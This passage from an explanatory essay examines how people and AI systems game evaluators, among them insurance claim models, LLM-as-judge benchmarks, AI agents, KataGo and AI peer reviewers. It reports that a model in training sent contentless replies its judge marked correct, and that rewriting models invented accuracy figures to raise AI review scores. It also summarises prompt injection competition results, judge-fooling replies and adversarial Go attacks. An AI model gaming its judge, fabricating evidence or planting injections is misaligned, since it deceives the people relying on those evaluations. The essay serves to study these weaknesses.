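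The model also assumes that people know the rule they face and respond to it optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who don't fully understand the rule, perhaps because it is complex or proprietary. Claimants are often in this position, and some will waste effort on tricks that don't work.

An evaluator can also change the incentives without adding more evaluators. According to *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), people who face a single pass-or-fail decision take the easiest way over the threshold, so they won't improve honestly if that takes more effort than gaming, unless someone subsidises it. But in the paper's model, a sequence of evaluations, each harder and more rewarding than the last, can make honest improvement worthwhile even when gaming takes less effort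 per unit.

Raising the threshold is simpler, but it has a drawback. In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that expects gaming sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. The higher threshold gives unqualified applicants less reason to manipulate their scores and more reason to improve. But it also gives qualified applicants more reason to manipulate theirs, since some who would have passed honestly now fall short.

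### Whether different evaluators discourage gaming

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture gives everyone the same target, but they argue that polyculture can reward gaming too, because an applicant can concentrate on one firm's algorithm.

In a made-up example, an applicant applies to ten firms that decide independently and has a 10 per cent chance at each. Gaming one firm's algorithm raises the chance there to 60 per cent, while the same effort spent on real improvement raises it to 14 per cent at every firm. The applicant's chance of at least one offer starts at 65 per cent and rises to 78 per cent with improvement or 85 per cent with gaming. If all ten firms used one algorithm and always gave the same answer, the chance would start at 10 per cent and rise to 14 per cent with improvement or 60 per cent with gaming. Gaming is the better choice in both cases, but its advantage is about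 7 percentage points when the firms decide independently and 46 when they share an algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a monoculture can discourage gaming if it averages the scores of many algorithms. With ten algorithms and the classroom's numbers, gaming one of them would add 3 to its score but only 0.3 to the average, while real improvement would add 2 to every score and so 2 to the average. This works only if a trick for one algorithm doesn't also work on the others, because an exploit that worked on all ten would add the full 3 to the average.

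In their college admissions example, having every college accept the same exams would give some students more control over their prospects and others less. They imagine that half of all colleges accept only the SAT, an American entrance exam, and the other half accept only its rival, the ACT. Most students prepare for one exam and apply to half the colleges, while students with enough time or money prepare for both and apply everywhere. If every college accepted both exams, each student could choose the one that suited them and apply anywhere, and preparing for the second exam would bring no advantage. They similarly argue that applying to more jobs, which is easier for wealthier applicants, improves an applicant's match under polyculture but not under monoculture.

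Hedden and Raghavan also consider the opposite worry, that monoculture leaves people too little control. If one firm's score followed a rejected applicant to the next firm, the applicant could not learn from the rejection and do better there. They answer that a reasonable algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as education. Overall, they find no compelling reason based on agency to prefer polyculture.

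That conclusion is fair for one person deciding how to spend effort, but someone who sells exploits earns more when more people face the same rule. In the college example, a coach who found a trick for the SAT could offer access to half the colleges under the divided system. If every college accepted either exam, the same trick would work at all of them, and the whole system would be only as secure as the exam that is easier to game.

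### Weaknesses that people share

People share many weaknesses, whereas a reach of 0.05 against human adjusters would require their weaknesses to be mostly different. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to favour attractive candidates and underestimate those with non-native accents, so an applicant who can disguise an accent may gain with many managers at once.

The evidence is better on anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just considered. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, an anchor moved decisions such as damages and prison terms by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. The data showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may be missing, so the true figure could be lower.

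Lawyers can exploit this by asking for more. In several of the experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues review, higher demands from the plaintiff led to higher awards on the same evidence. This might be reasonable if a large demand is a sign of serious harm, but in one study, raising the demand increased the award without changing how serious people thought the harm was. Some researchers found that absurdly high demands backfire, while others found that even these raise awards. In criminal cases, participants, including professional judges, moved their sentences towards the prosecutor's demand. Participants did so even when they knew the number was random.

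*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers a much wider literature and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations across 2,601 measured effects. The average remains large after a correction for extensive publication bias, but numbers that people merely happen to see have little or no effect.

An effect of 0.58 standard deviations is easy to discover, because by the formula for trials an attacker would need only about 47 cases in each group, which a busy law firm could collect. If the insurer's adjusters were as susceptible as the participants in the legal studies, a high opening demand would add 0.58 × $300 = $174 to the average claim, or $174,000 over 1,000 claims. The attacker would spend nothing on finding the trick, since it is common knowledge. The adjusters' valuations could still vary as much as before.

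Other human weaknesses depend on who is judging. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from two published abstracts, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each reader, one abstract included an extra sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense there. The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. This gain varied between readers with a standard deviation of 21.0, so the average gain was about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 in the illustration above. Because each reader rated both abstracts, an author would need only one group of about 157 readers to detect the effect.

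The effect varied widely between fields. The equation raised ratings by 6.6 points among readers with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and by 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. Eriksson found no effect among readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The participants were paid online and read only abstracts, so referees might react differently. Still, the results suggest that a varied group of judges resists a trick only if some of them can recognize it, so adding more sociologists would do little, even if they disagreed strongly about the research.

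### Coaching before language models

Tricks were also widespread long before institutions used language models as judges. Kleinberg and Raghavan list search-engine rankings and credit scores among the things people game. Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher, sometimes by making them more useful and sometimes only by making them look more relevant. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence, because people learn about it by observing the decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that job applicants were hiding keywords in white text years before the current wave of AI screening, and that the practice had resurfaced.

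Colossus, a program that helps insurers value injury claims, arrived in the United States in 1990, and more than 20 insurers had licensed it by the time of a class action that began in 2005, according to Legal Newsline. The legal training company BARBRI has offered injury lawyers a course on the factors that raise a claim's value and on how to deal with adjusters who use this kind of software. Much of this coaching may be legitimate, since a lawyer who properly documents a real injury helps the insurer reach the right figure. But the course shows that coaches will study a shared program when enough money depends on it, even when human adjusters are still involved.

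The company that controls such a program can also change every payment at once. The Consumer Federation of America (2012), in *Newly Released Court Documents Reveal Huge and Questionable Insurer Claims’ “Savings”*, reported that most of the largest American insurers used claims software that they could easily adjust to underpay all injured claimants. To get the same result from a large staff, an insurer would have to instruct or pressure its adjusters, who might object or tell others.

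Language exams show in the most detail how coaching works against an automated judge. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes the PTE Academic, an English test that the education company Pearson scores largely by computer. Coaches teach candidates to memorise an essay with gaps for the topic and fill them in during the exam. Pearson found the same templates in answers to many different questions. Preparation websites also offer templates for various other English tests, so a template can spread across exams as well as within one.

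Human raters do not reliably catch these templates. A well-made one can look relevant to its topic, and Hughes and Clesham say that expert raters struggle to recognise it. When two raters independently judged whether answers relied on memorised text, they agreed on 76.5 per cent of 2,000 essays and 82.3 per cent of 1,000 spoken answers. One reason raters miss templates is that each rater sees only a small share of the answers and may never have met a particular template.

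A central system can compare answers from all candidates and look for repeated text. In 2022 Pearson introduced automatic detection, which gave a score of zero to answers classified with high confidence as mostly memorised. In tests by Hughes and Clesham, it flagged 16 of the 1,530 essays on which two raters agreed, all of which the raters had passed. Pearson reviewed the 16 flagged essays and concluded that they all contained large amounts of template text. However, Pearson was checking its own product. It had also set the threshold high to avoid punishing honest candidates, so those who used templates more sparingly could still get through. The result still shows an advantage of having one judge, because when thousands of people use the same exploit, their similar answers all go to the same place.

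Some coaches also told candidates to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or talk unnaturally fast, advice that Hughes and Clesham say rested on incorrect assumptions about the scoring system. Candidates followed it anyway, so people may try to game a judge even when it is hard to understand. In 2024, Pearson began having human raters, who could see the detection system's findings, score the content of two types of spoken answer alongside the computer. Pearson (2025) announced a further scoring change that would combine AI and human experts to detect copied answers.

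## How far a single exploit reaches in tests of AI systems

The earlier comparison between one model and many adjusters assumed that an exploit works on 90 per cent of the claims the model reads. Real exploits can be less reliable. A forged invoice that fools the insurer's model on a flood claim may fail on a fire claim or on a competitor's model. It may also fail if the same model reads the same flood claim again, because language models choose their words partly at random. So besides its reach and its transfer rate, an exploit has a repeat rate, the chance that it works again on the same case and model. Researchers have measured all three, though mostly on chatbot answers, software agents and board games rather than insurance claims.

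### New cases

AI developers often compare chatbots by having a language model judge their answers to a standard set of questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a fake chatbot that gave every question the same reply, which answered none of them. In one of the tests, AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compared the reply with a real answer to each of 805 questions. The fake chatbot won 86.5 per cent of the comparisons after the test's usual correction for judges' bias towards long answers. The best verified result for a genuine chatbot was 57.5 per cent.

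Without the correction, and with each comparison counted as a win or a loss, the text won 84 per cent of the time. A reply that answers nothing should never win, so this figure directly measures the exploit's reach. It is close to the 90 per cent in the insurance example. Zheng and colleagues had not used any of the 805 questions to develop the text. The method also scored 83 per cent on a second test with 500 questions, and 9.55 out of 10 on a third with 80. However, such texts were not easy to find by chance, since replies that only urged the judge to choose them won less than 1 per cent of the time.

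*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler weakness, discovered by accident. The researchers were training a model to solve problems while a second model, the judge, checked its answers against the correct ones. The model in training stopped solving the problems and began to send short replies with no content, because the judge kept marking them as correct. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such replies on a range of judges. The table gives the share that each judge wrongly accepted on one set of factual and commonsense questions.

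| Judge | Average of the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

An attacker would use the most successful reply, so the right-hand column better indicates the danger. Even by that measure, the two strongest models were nearly immune. But reach also depended on the kind of question, and on a different set one of the replies fooled o1 10.8 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, which suggests that a judge fooled once by a reply tended to be fooled again. Retraining worked much better. After Zhao and colleagues trained two judges on 20,000 nearly empty answers marked as wrong, the judges accepted almost none of the ten replies, even though the training examples included none of them.

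AI judges from 2026 seem harder to fool with planted text, at least in routine tests. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, published in November 2026, found that they often became more accurate when an answer contained an injected instruction, apparently because they counted it against the answer. In one condition, the accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku model rose from 74.6 to 88.1 per cent. But these tests added ready-made injections to existing benchmarks, and a determined attacker would keep searching for one that worked. The result also does not hold everywhere. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, hidden text changed between 39 and 99 per cent of AI reviewers' recommendations on medical papers, depending on the model, even after a warning.

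The same judges were easier to sway with material that looked like part of a good answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, fake citations changed about 30 per cent of each conversational model's verdicts, including those of Anthropic's larger Opus model with reasoning switched on. Tone could matter even more. When answers were given an angry tone but the same substance, GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9 per cent of its verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found no judge that was robust in every test, and even small formatting changes could make judges less reliable.

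These figures count verdicts changed in either direction, so they don't measure reach. An angry tone, for example, doesn't help a claimant if it makes the model less generous. If all the changes caused by fake citations favoured the person who added them, the reach would be about 0.3, far below the 0.84 of the 2024 text but above the 0.2 at which the $100,000 search in the insurance example became profitable.

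### Repeated runs and other models

The largest body of evidence on repeat and transfer rates comes from a public competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants planted instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent would read while working for someone else. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action without showing its user any sign of it.

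The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these rates include every failed attempt, they mostly measure how hard exploits are to find and are a poor measure of how widely an exploit works once somebody has found it.

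Some attacks worked very widely. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 of the scenarios and on 9 of the models. The texts differed by only a sentence or a few words. These 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of those scenarios and models, so they don't show that every version worked everywhere. But the participant could adapt one idea from managing someone's email to quite different tasks with little further effort. An insurer's claims resemble one another far more than those scenarios did, so an exploit would probably need even less adapting.

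Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. How often an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on 44 to 81 per cent of attempts against each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded on 25 to 64 per cent of attempts against other vulnerable models, but on only 1 per cent against Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from the same family as Opus 4.5, and never against Opus 4.5 itself.

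Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. However, participants could switch between models and reuse whatever had worked, so some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may already have beaten several weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates. The sample is also small. With 44 attacks, chance alone could move each rate by 12 to 15 percentage points in either direction.

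Attacks that had worked on a model often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, but for some others the share was lower. Part of the reason is that the researchers selected attacks that had already worked once, which included some that had succeeded by luck. Suppose 1,000 different attacks each have a 10 per cent chance of working. About 100 will work on the first try and enter the collection, but only about 10 of those will work on the second.

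Randomness therefore gives some protection even when one model makes every decision. An exploit with a repeat rate of 0.5 would fail on about half of a fraud ring's claims, and each failure might draw attention. The low repeat rates also make the transfer rates look more serious. If an attack works only half the time on its original target, a 50 per cent success rate on another model means it works just as well there.

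Real attackers would usually have a harder time than the participants, because the competition let participants see the agent's conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, and developers have since replaced them. Newer versions can be much less vulnerable to old attacks. The collection of attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

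### A losing pattern in Go

The board game Go offers a fuller history of a single exploit, from its discovery through several attempts to fix it. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These attackers could query KataGo's neural network without limit but could not see its inner workings.

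The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games early while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule about when KataGo could end a game stopped the trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

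The new attacker exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. More thinking time helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

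The attacker had learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well, much as a claimant might learn what the insurer's model rewards without having suffered any damage. *Human games*, the researchers' record of matches against people, includes two games in which a novice beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

Good players could also learn the exploit with some study, although finding it had taken a great deal of computing power. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing the Financial Times, reports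 that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games.

The pattern also shows that a measured transfer rate can understate how far an exploit reaches. When Wang and colleagues tested their attacker against two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Yet Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same pattern, and other people have used it successfully against ELF OpenGo and several more programs. The attacker planned its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted the replies of other programs, while a person who understood the idea could adjust. An insurer that tested its model only with exact copies of tricks that had worked elsewhere could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

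### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games with a slightly different version of the attack.

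Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this repair and two other defenses. In one, they trained an attacker and then taught KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network.

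| Repair | Wins by known attacks | Wins by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack | 0% | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | a few per cent | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human player would barely notice the differences and would find them equally easy to defend against, but training on one variation did not reliably protect KataGo against the next. In February 2024 its developer added examples of these newer attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which again used a ring and won 56 per cent of games against the version released that May.

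The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program won only 4 per cent when the program considered eight times as many positions per move. But a different attacker won 42 per cent of games even when the program searched far more deeply than that. The new attackers also took much less computing power to produce than the programs they beat. The one with the 81 per cent win rate took less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on training its target.

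Tseng and colleagues concluded that stopping a fixed attack is easy, but that attackers who can keep looking for new ones have the advantage. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". An organisation that chooses a model for its low average error is not considering its worst cases.

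The ring attack also worked on a program with a different kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training all these programs by having them play against themselves, since a program that never faces an unfamiliar style of opponent may never have its weaknesses exposed. Models with different kinds of network can therefore share an exploit if developers trained them in similar ways, which matters for any plan to protect an institution by using several models.

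Go is unusually favourable to an attacker in some respects, because the attacking program could play its target as often as it liked and respond to every move, whereas a claimant usually submits a set of documents and waits. Go also helps the defender, because the rules are fixed and every move is visible. The exploit works on KataGo but hardly at all on people, since even a novice can learn to defend against the ring. A tournament that replaced human players with KataGo would therefore gain a new weakness.

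### People and models facing the same trick

People and language models differ sharply in how they respond to nudges, which are changes in how options appear that steer a choice without ruling anything out. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 language models a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player chooses among several baskets of prizes whose values are hidden, and can pay points to uncover some of the values before choosing. The baskets are laid out in a table, and each row shows how much of one type of prize they contain.

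One version of the game highlighted a row by making its values cheaper to uncover. When the row held the most valuable prize, this was helpful, and people started there 94 per cent of the time. When the row was not the best place to start, people still started there 57 per cent of the time. Eight of the models did so between 83 and 100 per cent of the time. Three of the strongest, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

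Replacing people with one of the more suggestible models would have made the misleading highlight about 1.5 to 1.75 times as effective. The percentages for the highlight include players who would have started with that row anyway. The increase is much smaller than the eighteenfold difference in the insurance example, where the exploit worked on 90 per cent of the claims the model read and 5 per cent of those the adjusters read.

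A second version of the game accounts for this by including rounds without the nudge. People picked a certain basket 51 per cent of the time when the game presented it like any other and 88 per cent of the time when it was the default, a rise of 37 percentage points. Several models started at about the same rate and rose by nearly 50 points, to 99 or 100 per cent. The default basket tended to be a good one, so both people and models earned more points by following it. Suggestibility hurt the models more when the game recommended a basket at random. People accepted an early random recommendation 35 per cent of the time, and many models accepted it significantly more often.

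Reasoning brought the best models closer to human behaviour but made them more expensive to run. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 per cent of the time and the early random suggestion 64 per cent of the time. Both figures fell when it reasoned for longer. But in the rounds with a default, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost more than 100 times as much. An organisation with thousands of routine cases therefore has a reason to pick the cheap setting, and may end up with a model that is more easily swayed than published tests of the same model would suggest.

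Reasoning does not always make agents much harder to steer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that choose products on a screen. Without a nudge, they would have chosen the target product half the time. When that product was preselected, agents without reasoning chose it about 92 per cent of the time and agents with high reasoning about 86 per cent. Reasoning made the agents more likely to follow a nudge based on social influence.

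The game is artificial, and its human players took part in a separate study, but tests in a more realistic setting had similar results. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 AI agents. They found people far less sensitive than the agents to prices, ratings, nudges and the order of products. In related work, the same group used an image-editing model to search for plausible changes to product pictures that would make AI models prefer them, and the resulting pictures also swayed people. An attacker could therefore use a model, which is cheap to test thousands of times, to find tricks that also work on human judges.

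## Peer review, where human noise and AI gaming have both been measured

Scientific peer review is one of the few settings where researchers have measured both how noisy human decisions are and how easily AI decisions can be gamed. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks other researchers to assess the work. Most of the measurements come from machine learning, where conferences are a main place to publish and the largest accept about a quarter of submissions. A paper usually gets three or four reviewers, who each list its strengths and weaknesses and score it. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends whether to accept it.

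Unlike an insurer, a conference also needs one kind of variation among its reviewers. It wants them to notice different problems in the same paper, but it doesn't want the paper's acceptance to depend on which reviewers it gets.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, ran a noise audit on their own decisions. They duplicated a random 10 per cent of submissions and gave the two copies to separate committees, who did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the 882 duplicated papers remaining when the first reviews came out, both committees accepted 99, only one accepted 203, and neither accepted the other 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew.

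The committees therefore disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers. That figure is low because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6 per cent). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate of 22.7 per cent, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, so the actual disagreement was only about a third lower than chance would produce.

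Some of the 203 papers were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the committees as agreeing wherever an area chair had marked a decision as borderline towards the other committee's decision, disagreement fell to 16 per cent. But the committees agreed even less about the best work. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only 3 papers were on both lists. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 found similar disagreement, on 25.9 per cent of 166 papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates this noise from the review records of another conference, ICLR, without duplicating any papers. Its simulated committees of three reviewers match the disagreement that NeurIPS observed in 2021.

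The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of about 0.58. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found a correlation of only 0.18 between individual human reviewers' scores for the same paper at ICLR 2026. Averaging accounts for much of the difference. If single scores have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers have a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.47 for r = 0.18 and four reviewers.

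Papers have no true score, so nobody can say how much of this variation is error. NeurIPS also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. An AI reviewer that always gave the same paper the same score would therefore remove noise, but nobody could directly measure the bias it introduced.

### How alike AI reviews are

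Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not let today's AI systems write reviews, partly because AI reviews are too similar to one another. They studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers at ICLR 2026. A commercial detector had labelled 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They also had AI models review 60 of the papers from scratch.

To compare reviews, they used a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content and wording get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two reviews is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the directions are identical. From this they built two measures:

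- IntraSim is the average similarity between different reviews of the same paper. For a paper with m reviews, it averages over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs.
- InterSim is the average similarity between reviews of different papers. In the 60-paper simulation, it compares only reviews by the same model.

A high IntraSim means a second review adds little to the first, while a high InterSim means a reviewer writes much the same thing whatever the paper contains.

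| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IntraSim, 60 papers | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| IntraSim, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| InterSim, 60 papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| InterSim, all ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

In the last row, the "human" reviews include those that people wrote with some AI help. The gap there is much smaller than in the simulation, and it halves when the comparison covers only reviews of similar length. The simulation's gap is larger partly because all its reviews came from one prompt, while the real reviewers presumably used many prompts and models. With that prompt, Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers. No five-word phrase appeared in even 1 per cent of the human reviews that Baumann and colleagues sampled.

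Two reviews with similar wording can still make different criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared the criticisms themselves, using a language model to list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap was the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR it rose from 12.0 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent for 2027, and the number of new problems that a third reviewer contributed fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

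Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Rewriting human reviews in an AI style raised their overlap by less than one point, so style explains only part of the gap. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent, perhaps because some reviewers use AI in ways that the detector misses. Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the increase.

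### Agreement and accuracy

In the 60-paper simulation, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49. Human reviewers' scores for the same papers correlated at 0.14 with one another and at 0.15 with the AI scores. The models could agree because they are good at recognising quality or because they share mistaken preferences.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.1 and Claude share errors. If reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between two reviewers' scores equals the product of each one's correlation with quality. Human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with each other, which implies that each reviewer's had a correlation with quality of √0.14, or about 0.37. GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with human scores, which implies 0.26 / 0.37 = 0.70 with quality. Claude's had a correlation of 0.12, which implies 0.32. If the two models' errors were also independent,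 their scores would have a correlation of about 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.22. Their actual correlation was more than twice that. With only 60 papers, though, all these correlations are imprecise, and Baumann and colleagues warn against reading much into them.

The models also gave higher scores than human reviewers. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while humans averaged 4.3. A conference could correct for a constant excess by subtracting it from every score, just as the insurer could deduct $100 from every payment.

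For the real reviews, Baumann and colleagues measured how well scores predicted acceptance. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI-generated review, the AUC was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI-generated ones.

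The comparison favours the human reviews in two ways. Most reviews were human, so the human averages usually contained more scores and less noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank, with an AUC of 0.798 for human reviews and 0.751 for AI reviews. The area chairs also read these reviews before deciding, and they may have ignored any that looked machine-written. The AUC measures agreement with the conference's decision, and the NeurIPS experiment showed that such decisions are noisy. All the scores together predicted acceptance best, with an AUC of 0.884.

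### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

Baumann and colleagues' second objection is that AI reviewers are easy to game. They gave a language model each of the 60 papers with an AI review of it and asked for a version that would score higher, a practice they call paper laundering. They then sent the new versions back to the AI reviewers. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the changes. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper.

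An average gain of 0.45 points is smaller than the 1.2-point difference between GPT-5.1's and Claude's usual scores, but it could matter for a paper near the threshold. The rewriting raised scores from all three reviewing models, though it tended to raise the GPT reviewers' scores more than Claude's. It also made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5 per cent more similar to one another.

Most of the edits were stylistic. On average, the rewriting added 78 per cent more hedging words (such as "may") and 45 per cent more emphatic words (such as "robust") than it removed. But when Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers that had gained at least a point, they found fabrications, including a section of invented accuracy figures and a new theorem without a proof.

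*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) mainly criticizes Baumann and colleagues for presenting laundering as cosmetic when their prompts did not forbid deeper changes and may have encouraged them. If the rewriting model adds false results, a higher score shows that the reviewer believed them, which is a different weakness from being swayed by style.

Hatzel and colleagues therefore separated the two. They took 984 papers submitted to the review system for computational linguistics conferences, about a third of which had been rejected, and had a model revise each one over ten rounds of review and editing. The constrained prompt allowed only superficial edits. The default prompt was based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt but left out the instructions that invited deeper changes. The adversarial prompt allowed the model to do whatever might get the paper accepted, including fabricating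 evidence. As a baseline, they had the same model review the unedited papers again.

| Setting | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Constrained | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Superficial editing raised the scores of 36 per cent of papers, but 27 per cent scored higher without any editing because the reviewer's scores vary from run to run. Editing added only about 9 percentage points. The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected, with 42 per cent scoring higher after constrained editing and 26 per cent without editing. The default setting had no significant effect at the strict threshold that Hatzel and colleagues chose, and the adversarial setting had a significant effect only for rejected papers.

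Permission to fabricate helped less than one would expect. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the editing model mostly declined to invent evidence, or that its additions contradicted the rest of the paper and the reviewer noticed. In practice, the model nearly always expanded the description of the methods.

The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Random variation can't explain Baumann and colleagues' average gain, since it would push scores down as often as up. But they used stronger models, more permissive prompts and a different kind of paper than Hatzel and colleagues did. Hatzel and colleagues used one fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both editor and reviewer, and did not test whether the edits would also raise scores from other models. Together, the studies suggest that rewriting gives a small average advantage that depends heavily on the models and prompts. At $0.25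 a paper, even a small advantage is worth having, and authors can test versions privately before they submit. However, the baseline shows that some of the gains they see will be luck.

*Review Arcade* also casts doubt on how much noise an AI reviewer would remove. Four open models each reviewed the same papers three times with the same prompt, and the three scores were not all equal for 40.5 per cent of papers. Changing the prompt affected the models' average error far more than repeating a run did. At best, the models' scores missed the human average by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for always guessing 2.5.

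Baumann and colleagues defend human review by arguing that tricks that work on one human reviewer do not transfer to others. They did not test this claim, and it is too strong. In Eriksson's experiment, a meaningless equation raised the ratings that many readers gave, though not the ratings from those trained in mathematics or science. Neither study showed human reviewers the original and rewritten papers, which a proper comparison of people and models would require.

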